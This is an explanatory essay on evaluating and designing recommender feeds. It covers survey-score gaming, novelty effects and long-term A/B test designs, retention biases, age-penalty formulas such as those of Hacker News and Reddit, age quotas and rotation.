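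Publishers can also game the model that predicts survey answers, rather than the survey itself. If the model relies on predicted likes and watch time, it will reward some of the same tricks as engagement ranking. If serious-looking headlines usually get good answers, publishers can put them on trivial stories. New, randomly sampled survey answers would eventually expose this, as long as the site keeps collecting them and retraining the model.

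Companies have the most opportunity to game the score because they write the questions. Participants in the workshop said a company could try different wordings until an innocuous question supports a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A site could guard against this by committing to a question before it sees the results, then judging the new feed by a different question not used in the ranking. If people say the posts match their interests more closely but no more of them say their time was well spent, the new ranking has probably raised the survey score without making the feed more valuable to them.

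## How much of an early clickthrough gain lasts?

Most of the live tests of survey-based ranking lasted a week or two, and LessWrong took its first measurement after about 18 hours. A feed that passes such a test may run for years. Over that time, readers get used to it and some leave, so the lift may end up very different from the one the site measured.

### Why the first days mislead

A novelty effect is a change in users' behaviour that is caused by something new and fades as they get used to it. Readers who find an unfamiliar list on the front page may click around to see what's in it. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, give an example from Microsoft, where they worked. When the MSN home page began opening its link to Hotmail, an email service, in a separate tab, users clicked the link more, probably because they were surprised and tried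 it several times. The effect shrank but stayed positive, and Microsoft kept the change. A change with a novelty effect can therefore still be worth making, though it is less valuable than it first seemed.

Dislike of change has the opposite effect and can hide a real gain for a while. Regular readers know where to find things on the old page, and they are slower or more irritable on the new one until they learn their way around. Kohavi and colleagues call this a primacy effect.

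The first days also over-represent frequent visitors. Suppose a site has 20,000 readers who visit every day and 80,000 who visit on one day in ten. On day one, all of the daily readers and about 8,000 of the occasional ones visit, so daily readers make up 71% of visitors but only 20% of the audience. If the new feed raises CTR by 25% for daily readers and 5% for the others, the average lift per reader is 19% on day one. After two weeks, most of the occasional readers have visited at least once, and the average lift across everyone who has visited so far is down to 10%, even though no reader's behaviour has changed.

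A new model also starts with little data. The algorithm that Claussen and colleagues tested against a newspaper editor needed about five visits from a reader before it outperformed the editor, so anyone who stopped the test on the second day would have rejected it.

These effects can cancel out. If novelty fades as fast as the model improves, the daily lift will look steady, and the site's operators may wrongly conclude that neither is happening.

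### A lift of 25% that settles at 8%

In the invented series below, the old feed's CTR stays at 4%. The new feed has a lasting lift of 8%, plus a novelty effect that adds 17 points on the first day and shrinks by a fifth each day after that.

| Day | CTR, new feed | Lift that day | Average lift so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 4.76% | 18.9% | 21.8% |
| 7 | 4.50% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
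| 14 | 4.36% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| 28 | 4.32% | 8.0% | 11.0% |

The average in the last column is the sort of figure a company's test software usually displays, and it falls much more slowly than the daily lift. After two weeks the daily lift is close to its final level, but the average is still nearly 14%, and after four weeks it is 11%. Leaving out the first week brings the four-week average down to 8.8%. Kohavi and colleagues suggest doing this because they found that differences usually stabilise after about a week.

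Real series are much noisier. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that even if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% margin of error that the test will have after three weeks. The second day's result has a 55% chance. A running average includes all the earlier days, so the effect of an unusual first day fades gradually, which looks like a trend. In one A/A test they chart, where there was no new feature, a key metric began clearly negative and climbed towards zero over four days, as though users were warming to a change.

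A falling curve is weak evidence of a novelty effect, because chance or a changing mix of readers can produce the same decline. A big news story in the first week could too, if the new feed happened to handle it well.

Kohavi and colleagues think most suspected novelty and primacy effects are statistical artefacts of this kind. They found no experiment in which these effects turned a statistically significant result in one direction into a significant result in the other, and real gains grew more often than they shrank. This is reassuring for a site worried that its 25% gain will become a loss within a few weeks. It is weaker evidence against harm that takes months to appear, and it doesn't show whether readers endorse what they click on.

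### New readers and staggered starts

The easiest check is to calculate the lift separately for people who joined the site after the test began. They never used the old feed, so they can't find the new one novel by comparison or miss the old one. If the lift falls from 25% to 8% among existing readers but stays around 8% throughout among new readers, novelty is a good explanation for the fall.

But new readers differ from old ones in other ways. They may have come from a search engine to read one article, and a personalised feed has no data on them yet. A stable lift of 3% among them might mean that the lift will settle at 3% for everyone, or just that the feed works less well for new readers. There are also usually few of them.

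A staggered start avoids this problem by comparing existing readers with each other. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) sets out the simplest version, which divides users at random into three groups and the test into two periods. One group keeps the old version, another gets the new version from the start, and the last one switches to it halfway through. With invented CTRs:

| Group | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
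|---|---|---|
| Always old | old feed, 4.00% | old feed, 4.20% |
| Early start | new feed, 4.80% | new feed, 4.54% |
| Late start | old feed, 4.00% | new feed, 5.04% |

The early group's lift falls from 20% to 8%. In weeks 3 and 4, the early and late groups have the same feed on the same days and differ only in how long they have had it. The late group's lift is 20%, the same as the early group's at first, so the fall must come from readers getting used to the feed. If the late group's lift had also been 8%, the cause would have been something about the later dates, such as different news.

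This design requires little beyond some planning, and it would suit a site like LessWrong, which can't run a test for several months. But it doesn't show how the early group will behave after a year.

### Returning both groups to the same feed

Google's search-advertising team wanted to know whether seeing bad ads makes people less likely to click on ads in future. The difficulty was that these lasting changes in people were small compared with the immediate effects of showing different ads, and the immediate effects themselves drifted with the seasons and with other updates. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, write that they found it "basically impossible" to correct for this drift with a statistical model. They changed the experiment instead:

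1. Before the test, both groups get the same version, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group then gets the new version for a long time, typically about three months, while the other keeps the old one.
3. Afterwards both groups get the same version again. Hohnhold and colleagues call this the post-period.

During the post-period, both groups see ads chosen in the same way, so any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they experienced during the test.

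A news site could do the same with its feed. Suppose it puts everyone back on the old feed after eight weeks, and the readers who had the new feed now click on 3.8% of impressions, compared with 4.0% for the others. They have become 5% less likely to click, perhaps because they have learned to distrust the headlines. If the new feed raises CTR by 15% among readers who have never seen it, the lasting lift is about 9% (1.15 × 0.95 ≈ 1.09), assuming the 5% drop applies equally to both feeds.

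The post-period gives no results until the test is over. Google solved this by adding a group that gets the new version but is made up of different people each day, drawn from a large pool that otherwise gets the old version. On any day, the site can then compare people who have had the new version for weeks with people who are seeing it for that day only.

Google found that after each of ten changes to its ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same speed each time. If such a curve has a time constant of 30 days (an invented figure), 37% of the eventual change will have happened by the end of a two-week test, and 63% by the end of a month-long test.

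In the full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and colleagues conclude that people became more or less willing to click depending on how relevant earlier ads had been and how good the pages they linked to were. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to put more emphasis on satisfaction after the click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the paper says was good for both users and the business.

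This is the best evidence here that people learn from disappointing clicks. An ad that leads to a poor page is much like a headline that oversells its article, so a feed with a lot of clickbait may well reduce its readers' trust in the same way. But people who ignore Google's ads still need its search results, whereas readers who stop trusting a news feed have no reason to open it. The feed could lose those readers altogether, and the CTR of those who remain wouldn't show the loss.

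Kohavi and colleagues also found, by accident, that a test can affect users after it ends. After a 47-day test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, they turned the new version off and kept tracking both groups, whose visit rates took about three weeks to converge again. In another test, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and they hadn't fully recovered after three months. Bing used to reuse the same groups of users in successive experiments, so the lingering effects of one test distorted the results of the next.

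Their remedy is to draw new random groups for every test and compare how the groups behave in the days before the test starts. If the groups already differ noticeably, the site draws again. LessWrong found a gap between its two groups only after its test had begun, and a check like this would have caught it earlier.

### Keeping some readers on the old version

A long-term holdout is a small random group that doesn't get a change, or any of a series of changes, for months or years after everyone else does. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes using an existing holdout at Facebook. The company has withheld ads from 0.5% of its users since 2013, so researchers could study people who had gone nine years without them. Measuring for longer can change the result. When Pandora, a music-streaming service, varied the number of ads it played, the long-run response was three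 times what a month-long experiment would have shown.

A feed's holdout would show the combined effect of the ranking changes, but not which of them was responsible. Engineers also have to keep an old system running, and people who delete their cookies or buy a new phone may land in the wrong group. A site can avoid most of this mixing if people log in.

Readers who leave during the test are harder to deal with. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* describes the assumption that what a long test measures represents the long-term effect. This assumption fails if the new feed changes which readers remain. Suppose half the readers in each group click on 6% of impressions and half click on 2%, so CTR is 4%. The new feed doesn't make anyone click more, but it annoys the readers who click less, and half of them leave. CTR among the remaining readers is now 4.67%, an apparent lift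 of 17%, although the group makes 12.5% fewer clicks in total. The site should divide total clicks by the number of readers originally assigned to the group, counting zero clicks for those who left.

### When the feed is learning too

The post-period works only if both groups see the same thing once the test has ended, and in a personalised feed they don't. A reader who spent eight weeks clicking on crime stories in the new feed takes that history back to the old feed, which will now show more crime stories. If this reader keeps clicking more often than before, either the reader has changed or the feed's model of the reader has. Similarly, in the X experiment, people in the ranked feed followed new accounts and then saw posts from those accounts in their chronological feeds too.

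Google's design with daily groups has the same weakness. Readers with long exposure have profiles built from their clicks on the new feed, while readers who get it for one day have profiles built from their clicks on the old one. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) proves that personalisation biases this comparison. It proposes experiments that alter the personalisation itself to create the variation that the usual designs lack.

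A simple version for a news site would save a copy of every reader's profile before the test. When both groups return to the old feed, it would use the saved profile for a random half of each group and the updated one for the other half. Invented results might look like this:

| Profile the feed uses | CTR, had the old feed | CTR, had the new feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved before the test | 3.90% | 3.71% | −5% |
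| Updated during the test | 4.00% | 4.08% | +2% |

Both groups' recommendations now come from the saved profiles, which contain nothing from the test, so the 5% drop shows that the readers have become less willing to click. An ordinary post-period would have used the updated profiles and shown a 2% gain, because the new feed had learned enough about its readers to outweigh their growing reluctance to click. The site would want to know about both effects.

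Shared training data distorts the comparison even during the test. Many sites log clicks from both groups together and train both groups' models on that log. Suppose the new feed shows some random items to learn what readers like. The random items lower its CTR by 2%, but training on the resulting data raises CTR by 5% in both groups. The test shows a 2% loss, so the site drops a change that would have raised CTR by about 3% for everyone.

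Analysts can just as easily make the opposite error, mistaking the spread of clickbait to the control group for novelty wearing off. When a new feed promotes lurid headlines, the log fills with clicks on them. If the old feed's model trains on that log, it begins to promote them too, and the clickthrough gap between the two groups narrows.

A site can prevent this by training each model only on its own group's clicks. But if the new feed has 5% of the readers, its model learns from a nineteenth as much data as the old one. For a fair test, the site could also train the old model on a random 5% of readers and compare the two. Both will do worse than a model trained on the full log, which may be too great a loss for a small site.

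### Readers who join and leave

Even a clean test on a fixed feed can point the wrong way if the readership is still adjusting. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows this with a model in which new users arrive at a constant rate and the chance that a user leaves in each period is

chance of leaving = (1 − q) × (1 − e)

Here q is the quality of that user's recommendations, as measured by something like CTR or completion rate, and e is the user's loyalty, which the system can't observe. Ma considers two kinds of user, one that the system serves well (q = 0.75) and one that it serves badly (q = 0.25). Within each kind, loyalty can be high (e = 0.75) or low (e = 0.25).

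Eventually, arrivals balance departures and the number of each kind of user stops changing. Both kinds arrive at the same rate, but the well-served users leave more slowly, so they come to make up three-quarters of the total.

Now a developer launches a new algorithm that raises quality for badly served users from 0.25 to about 0.44 and lowers it for well-served users from 0.75 to about 0.70. The table follows from Ma's formulas, with one unit of new users arriving in each period.

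| | Before | Just after launch | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Well-served users | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.49 |
| Badly served users | 1.78 | 1.78 | 2.37 |
| All users | 7.11 | 7.11 | 6.86 |

An A/B test would show higher average quality and fewer people leaving. The user base grows for two periods and stays above its old level until the seventh. It then settles about 3.5% below that level, and average quality is lower too. If a period is a month, as it might be on a site with monthly subscriptions, a test lasting half a year could still look successful.

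Early results can mislead because changes in retention show up at different speeds in the two groups. Badly served users used to leave quickly, so keeping more of them has a visible effect at once. Well-served users leave so rarely that a slight increase in departures takes many months to add up.

This reversal requires fairly special conditions. In Ma's model, the proportional gain in quality for the badly served users must be more than nine times the proportional loss for the others, and in the example it is twelve times. Users in the model never return after leaving and have no memory of earlier periods, and Ma doesn't test the result on real data. Still, the kind of change that causes the reversal is a natural one for a site to make, since improving a feed for casual visitors while making it slightly worse for regulars seems sensible.

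A site can look for the problem by working out departure rates separately for regular and casual readers. In the long run,

number of readers = arrivals per month / share who leave per month

If the site gains 1,000 regular readers each month and loses 5% of its regulars, it will settle at 20,000 regulars. If the new feed raises the monthly loss to 6%, that number will eventually fall to about 16,700, but after one month the site will have only about 200 fewer regulars than it would have had with the old feed.

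### Counting visits instead of clicks

A bug in a Bing experiment once gave people very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search more often to find what they wanted, and the ads looked better compared with the results. Both measures were among the company's main long-term goals, so judged by them, the bug had improved the search engine.

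To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judges experiments, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of queries per session is hard to interpret because it can fall when people find their answers quickly or when they give up. The number of users in each group can't be used to judge the result because the experiment fixes it.

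Total clicks on a feed are likewise the number of readers times visits per reader times clicks per visit. A new ranking that raises clicks per visit by 10% and lowers visits per reader by 3% still raises total clicks by 6.7%. Neither total clicks nor CTR would show that readers are coming back less often.

Amazon made a mistake of this kind with pop-up ads. Linden (2012), who worked there, recalls that the ads won their A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed up for months before his colleagues could show that the ads hurt customers' happiness and long-term revenue.

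*Notifications* (2022), by Facebook analysts, describes a test that sent some people far fewer notifications, keeping only those they were most likely to find useful. These people used the app less at first, but over the following months the loss shrank and then became a gain, and they were also more satisfied. Facebook would have rejected the change if the test had lasted only two weeks. The test concerned notifications, not ranking, and the evidence comes from the company itself, though Facebook has no obvious motive to invent a reason to send fewer notifications.

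In *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), Netflix engineers Guo, Tong and colleagues list short-term evaluation as a common mistake in the recommender industry and warn that it can harm retention and the variety of what people see.

The main objection to counting visits is that most changes to a feed barely alter how often people come, so the effects are hard to detect. In a talk about Bing, Kohavi (2012) called sessions per user hard to move and said that important experiments ran on 10–20% of all users to detect small effects. Running the test for longer doesn't help much, so the site needs to include more users. Extra days steadily shrink the margin of error for CTR, but Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin for sessions per user hardly changed over a month, because differences between heavy and light users grew as fast as the data did.

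If the standard deviation of visits per reader equals the average, the usual formula gives

readers needed in each group ≈ 15.7 / (relative change)²

Detecting a 1% change in visits takes about 157,000 readers in each group. With 921 readers in each, the size of LessWrong's test group, a site could reliably detect only changes of about 13% or more. Small sites can't measure retention well, so they will usually have to rely on surveys or on reading the recommendations themselves.

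### Which items bring people back?

A large site can measure whether a new feed as a whole brings people back, but to rank items by return visits, it also needs to know which items contributed to those visits. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, explain that return visits are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation. They therefore look for quicker signals to use in place of return visits.

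Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of visits instead. In their model, every item a person reads temporarily raises the rate at which they return to the site. Part of the increase comes from the pull of the item and vanishes quickly. The rest comes from its usefulness and fades slowly. Written simply:

visit rate = usual rate + Σ (pull × fast decay + usefulness × slow decay)

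The sum includes everything the person has read. Suppose a furious argument raises someone's visit rate by 0.3 visits a day, and the increase halves every 12 hours. Suppose also that a good explainer raises it by only 0.05, but that increase halves every two weeks.

| | Argument | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits in the first day | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Extra visits in total | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The argument brings in three times as many next-day returns as the explainer, so a site that counts those returns will prefer it. Over the longer run, the explainer brings in almost five times as many visits. Agarwal and colleagues show that, given enough data, the model can separate the two components, so a site could rank by usefulness alone. They have tested it only on artificial data generated by the same kind of model, so it isn't clear how well the separation would work on real people, whose visits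 also depend on the news, the weather and holidays.

The more basic difficulty is that the model treats anything with a lasting effect on visits as useful, and that includes habit. Someone who has learned to open an app in every idle moment will return for months, whether or not they are glad they do. Other things that bring people back have little to do with what the site shows, such as notifications, or friends they can't find anywhere else. Retention can also undercount value. A feed that tells a commuter everything she needs in one visit may get fewer visits from her than one that makes her check three times.

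Meta's surveys suggested that a video can be worth someone's time without bringing them back the next day. Return visits are harder to fake than clicks, because readers click on a misleading headline before the article disappoints them but decide whether to return afterwards. Return visits still only measure behaviour, though, and people can return on impulse.

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues that a feed should instead serve people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. It suggests surveying people or relying on signals that take some thought or effort to give. During a long experiment, a site could survey a random sample of everyone it assigned to each feed, including people who have stopped visiting. If the new feed's readers visit more often, the gain is probably real if they are also more likely to call the time well spent, but the extra visits reflect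 habit if more of them wish they visited less.

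## What do age penalties, recency penalties and rotation do to a feed?

A good explainer can bring readers back for weeks if they get to see it, but many feeds push an article out of view within a day. They do this with an age penalty, which lowers an item's score as the item ages. A recency penalty lowers the score or share of new items so that older ones can appear. A site may use both at once, as LessWrong did with its old formula and its quotas.

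### Two formulas that push old posts down

The formula LessWrong borrowed from Hacker News divides votes by a power of age:

score = votes / (age + b)^a

Hacker News measures age in hours and uses b = 2 and a = 1.8. The constant b keeps a post that is a few minutes old from getting an enormous score, and a sets how fast the score falls.

| | Newer post | Older post |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 20 | 100 |
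| Age | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| (age + 2)^1.8 | 18.1 | 352 |
| Score | 1.10 | 0.28 |

The newer post has a fifth of the votes but scores about four times as high. The older one would need about 390 votes to match that score.

This is a simplified version. *How ranking works* (Shirriff, 2013) gives the fuller formula from the site's published code, which subtracts one vote, raises the rest to the power 0.8 and multiplies the result by various penalties. Under the fuller formula, the newer post scores about five times as high before any penalties. Age eventually outweighs votes because its exponent is larger, as *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) points out. Under the simplified formula, a post that collects a steady ten votes an hour scores 1.14 after ten hours but only 0.24 after a hundred.

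Shirriff checked the formula by downloading the site's top 60 articles every minute. Most articles ranked where the formula put them, but some ranked consistently lower, which revealed the penalties. On average, about 20% of the articles on the front page had been penalized. One article dropped from fifth place to 22nd as soon as it received its 40th comment, because the site penalizes posts that attract more comments than votes. Even with a simple public formula, then, readers may not be able to tell why a post has disappeared.

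Reddit's classic "hot" formula uses a logarithm:

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + posting time in seconds / 45,000

45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, so a post that is 12.5 hours newer has the same advantage as one with ten times the votes. In the example above, the older post would need about 960 votes to catch up. Reddit changed the formula in January 2014, according to mbillard's *An introduction to ranking algorithms seen on social news aggregators*.

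The two formulas also differ in how they rank posts as time passes. If nobody votes on either post for another day, Reddit's formula keeps them in the same order, because both have aged by the same amount. The Hacker News formula moves the older post ahead, because it is now less than twice as old as the newer one (50 hours against 29), whereas a day earlier it was more than five times as old (26 hours against 5).

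Both rules come close to banning very old posts. To match a three-hour-old post with 20 votes, a month-old post would need about 154,000 votes on Hacker News and a 59-digit number of votes on Reddit.

Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, combines the two by dividing the logarithm of the votes by a power of age. With an exponent of 1.8, the day-old post above would need over 10²⁶ votes to catch up. Lemmy's *about ranking* (2019) says the formula won't bury older popular comments, but that can only hold among comments of similar age.

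*Deriving the Reddit Formula* justifies an age penalty by assuming that people get something out of a story only if they haven't seen it, and that the chance that a random visitor hasn't seen it falls exponentially as the story ages. Age then stands in for whether a visitor has seen the story, which makes sense if the site doesn't record that. If it does log impressions, it can check them directly, and they would show that someone who visits once a month has missed nearly everything.

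### Recent activity on Reddit's popular feed

A feed can also reward what is happening now instead of the running total. Reddit's r/popular, a list of trending posts that is the same for everybody, seems to do this. In the 2022–23 data that Chan and colleagues collected, posts stayed in the top 100 for 6.1 hours on average. They estimated how a doubling of each factor, with the others held equal, changed the odds that a post would still be in the top 50 two minutes later:

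| Doubling of | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Votes in the last ten minutes | +161% |
| Total comments | +92% |
| Comments in the last ten minutes | +19% |
| Age | −39% |
| Total score | −48% |

The last row looks odd because a higher score should help. Chan and colleagues suspect that their models leave out something related to score. Another possibility is that when two posts have equal recent votes, the one with the higher total has passed its peak.

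In December 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that r/popular "sucks" and mainly shows what the most active users like, according to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025). Reddit planned to replace it as the default with personalised feeds, whose preferences for newer or older posts come largely from training data.

### How a recommender learns to prefer new items, or old ones

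A learned recommender can favour new items even without an age penalty. Suppose readers click on 5% of the items they see, new or old, but the site gives 80% of its impressions to new items and 5% to old ones. Out of 100,000 impressions, new items get 4,000 clicks and old items get 250. A recommender trained only on the clicks will treat new items as 16 times as popular, although readers are equally likely to click on either when they see it. It will then recommend more new items, which will skew the next batch of training data even further towards them.

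Training on impressions as well as clicks should prevent this, because 250 clicks on 5,000 impressions is also 5%. But if the archive holds 10,000 old posts, each averages half an impression, far too little to show which posts are good. A model that ranks uncertain items lower will then keep recommending items with more data. This is probably what happened at LessWrong.

Large platforms usually report the opposite drift. *Warmer for Less* (2025), from Pinterest, explains that models trained on past engagement favour well-established content and can keep showing people the same things. Items that have been on the site for years have a long record of clicks, which new items lack. The direction of the drift therefore depends on which items have collected clicks in the existing feed.

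*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a well-known way to correct a model's drift towards old videos. Suppose every video gets 900 views in its first week and 100 in each later week, and the model trains on four weeks of data. A week-old video has 900 views in the log and a four-week-old one has 1,200, so the older video looks more popular, even though the newer one got nine times as many views in the latest week.

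YouTube's engineers trained their model with an extra input recording how long ago each logged view took place. The model could then learn that an older video's views mostly came from weeks ago. When the system made recommendations, the engineers set this input to zero so that it predicted what people would watch now. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of the engineers' paper, reports that this brought the predictions much closer to videos' actual popularity over time. It also quotes the engineers as saying that users prefer fresh content, "though not at the expense of relevance".

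This remedy wouldn't have helped LessWrong, which already had too many new posts. A site with that problem could adapt the idea by training the model with each post's age at the time a reader saw it, then setting that age to the same value for every post when making recommendations. The model would then rank posts as if they were all equally old. It would still need some impressions of old posts to learn from, and it would ignore age even where age matters to readers.

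### What works on YouTube Music now

*PinEqualizer*, a 2026 paper from Pinterest, describes two of the many ways engineers can now change the balance between old and new items. The first is to feed an item's age into the model together with its engagement history, so that the model can treat 50 clicks on a day-old item differently from 50 clicks on a year-old one. The second is to apply dropout to the engagement figures, which hides some of them during training so that the model relies less on an item's past engagement.

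The best comparison of such methods is *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which reports A/B tests of six changes to the YouTube Music home page. Each test lasted two weeks and involved millions of daily visitors. The existing model tended to recommend songs people had already played, and the researchers wanted to promote new releases, meaning songs and albums up to seven days old. The table gives the results for five of the changes.

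| Change | Engagement with new releases | Engagement with music new to the listener | Home page engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores of new releases | no clear change | no clear change | −0.28% |
| Spread items across release ages | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Give recent training data more weight | no clear change | +0.91% | no clear change |
| Correct for position on the page | −3.39% | +4.70% | no clear change |
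| Boost items the model is unsure about | +3.30% | no clear change | no clear change |

The first and simplest change failed. Impressions of new releases jumped in the first few days, but people didn't click on many of the extra ones. Other parts of the system then ranked those items lower because their impressions had been ignored, and within days impressions of new releases were back to their usual level. Ranganathan and colleagues conclude that a continuously trained system tends to undo any rule applied to its final scores.

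A mild recency penalty on a news feed could fail for the same reason if the model gradually learned to give new items higher scores before the penalty was applied. A strict quota is harder to undo because it fixes the share of each age group directly. The second row is the closest test of a quota here, but it used a soft demotion, which also reduced the variety of artists by 1.17%. Music also differs from news because people will play the same song many times.

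The fourth row shows that an item can be recently released but already familiar to the reader, or the reverse. Correcting for position helped people find unfamiliar music but hurt new releases, partly because new releases by famous artists had benefited from the old bias. Designers who want a feed to show fresh items therefore have to decide whether "fresh" means recently released or unfamiliar to the reader.

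### What an age quota does to CTR

LessWrong chose quotas, which caused most of the drop in its clickthrough rate. The invented figures below show how quotas can lower the rate even when no reader clicks less often on any item.

| Age of item | CTR | Share of impressions before | Share of impressions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8% | 80% | 20% |
| Middling | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Old | 4% | 5% | 50% |
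| Whole feed | | CTR 7.35% | CTR 5.10% |

The site's CTR has dropped by 31%, entirely because of a composition effect. The drop would be the same however good or bad the old items were, as long as 4% of impressions led to a click. To find out what happened to value, the site's operators also need to know how many of the people who clicked endorse what they opened. The next table shows three possibilities with the same CTRs.

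| Clickers who endorse new / middling / old items | Endorsed reads per 100 impressions, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% / 60% | 4.41 | 3.06 |
| 40% / 60% / 80% | 3.17 | 3.14 |
| 30% / 60% / 90% | 2.55 | 3.18 |

The quota cuts readers' endorsed reads by nearly a third in the first row and raises them by a quarter in the last. New items get twice as many clicks as old ones here, so replacing a new item with an old one raises endorsed reads only if the old item's clickers endorse it at more than twice the rate of the new item's clickers. That condition is hard to meet, and a team that likes its archive may be too quick to assume it holds.

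The middle row is the hardest to judge. Endorsed reads barely change, but clicks that readers don't endorse fall from 4.18 to 1.96 per 100 impressions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a disappointing click is for the reader. This would be hard to settle with votes, because people vote less on old items even when they like them. The site would do better to survey readers about items of each age.

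These figures leave out two complications of real quotas. First, if the recommender starts with the most clickable old items, a larger quota forces it to add less clickable ones, and the CTR of old items may fall below 4%. Second, a site that reserves half of its slots for old items but puts them at the bottom of the page will give them far fewer than half of its impressions, because many readers never scroll that far.

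### When being new is part of the value

Some items lose their value over time. "Harbour bridge to close until Monday" is useless by Tuesday, and no quota should bring it back. A high CTR on new items may just mean that people come to a news site for news. The German newspaper editor who competed with an algorithm did better on days with surprising news, when readers' past clicks were poor predictors of what they wanted.

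A single age formula can't suit every kind of item. Under the Hacker News formula, a three-hour-old post loses half its score in about the next two hours and 20 minutes if nobody votes. That may be about right for a football result, but it is far too fast for an essay on how to read statistics, which will be just as good next year. The bridge story should keep its place until the bridge reopens, then drop out of the feed.

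*Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) distinguishes items that decay as interest in them fades from items that a later one supersedes, as when a report of 12 injured replaces one of eight. The paper describes common practice as a mixture of fixed age limits and rules based on engagement. Its own system includes a model that predicts an item's lifetime traffic from its content, before anyone has clicked on it. The system removes stale items before ranking.

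A smaller site can get much of the benefit by labelling items. Editors could give the bridge story an expiry date, apply a steep age penalty to live reports and exempt guides and essays from it. The site could then apply its quota only to items that don't go out of date, leaving a few slots at the top for today's news. Labelling takes some work for each item, and somebody has to notice when an old guide has become wrong.

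### Rotation

Age rules treat an item the same way whether or not a reader has seen it. Rotation moves an item down a reader's feed, or removes it, after the reader has been shown it and hasn't clicked. Without rotation, readers may get the same top recommendations on every visit, as LessWrong's readers did at first.

One ignored impression is weak evidence, so a site shouldn't retire items too quickly. Suppose half of a feed's recommendations interest a given reader, who clicks on those 10% of the time, and the rest get a click 1% of the time. The chance of a click on the next showing then falls as the reader ignores an item more often:

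| Times ignored | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click next time | 5.5% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

If the next item on the list has a 4% chance of a click, the feed should switch after seven or eight showings. It should switch sooner for headlines that readers can use without opening the story, like the one about the bridge, and later for items near the bottom of the screen, which readers may not have noticed. Like the quota, though, this calculation is designed to increase clicks. The feed replaces items that readers don't click, but it may replace one lurid headline with another.

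GroupLens, the research group behind the film-rating site MovieLens, tested a rotation method called cycling on the site's users. After someone had viewed a recommended film several times, the site moved it down and moved up films from lower on the list. One version did this during a visit, and another only between visits. A separate method, serpentining, spread the best recommendations over several pages in a zigzag, so that people who kept browsing would keep finding good films instead of ever-worse ones. With three pages, for example, the top film might go on page 1, the second on page 2, the third and fourth on page 3, and the fifth back on page 2.

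| Method | Activity | Opting out |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling during a visit | more | more |
| Cycling between visits | more | no significant increase |
| Serpentining | more | no significant increase |

Activity included page views, ratings, clicks and films added to wish lists. Many people who were given cycling during a visit turned it off, perhaps because a film they had noticed could be gone when they went back to the previous page. Those who kept it became especially active, though this may partly reflect who stayed, since people who disliked the changes had left the group.

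Users also found the cycled lists fresher but less accurate, and the serpentined lists less accurate too. In a sense they were right, because both methods deliberately hold back some of the films that the site predicts a user will rate highest. Combining the two methods worked less well than using either alone. Users did more on the site but thought less of its recommendations, which supports GroupLens's warning that more activity doesn't necessarily mean a better experience.
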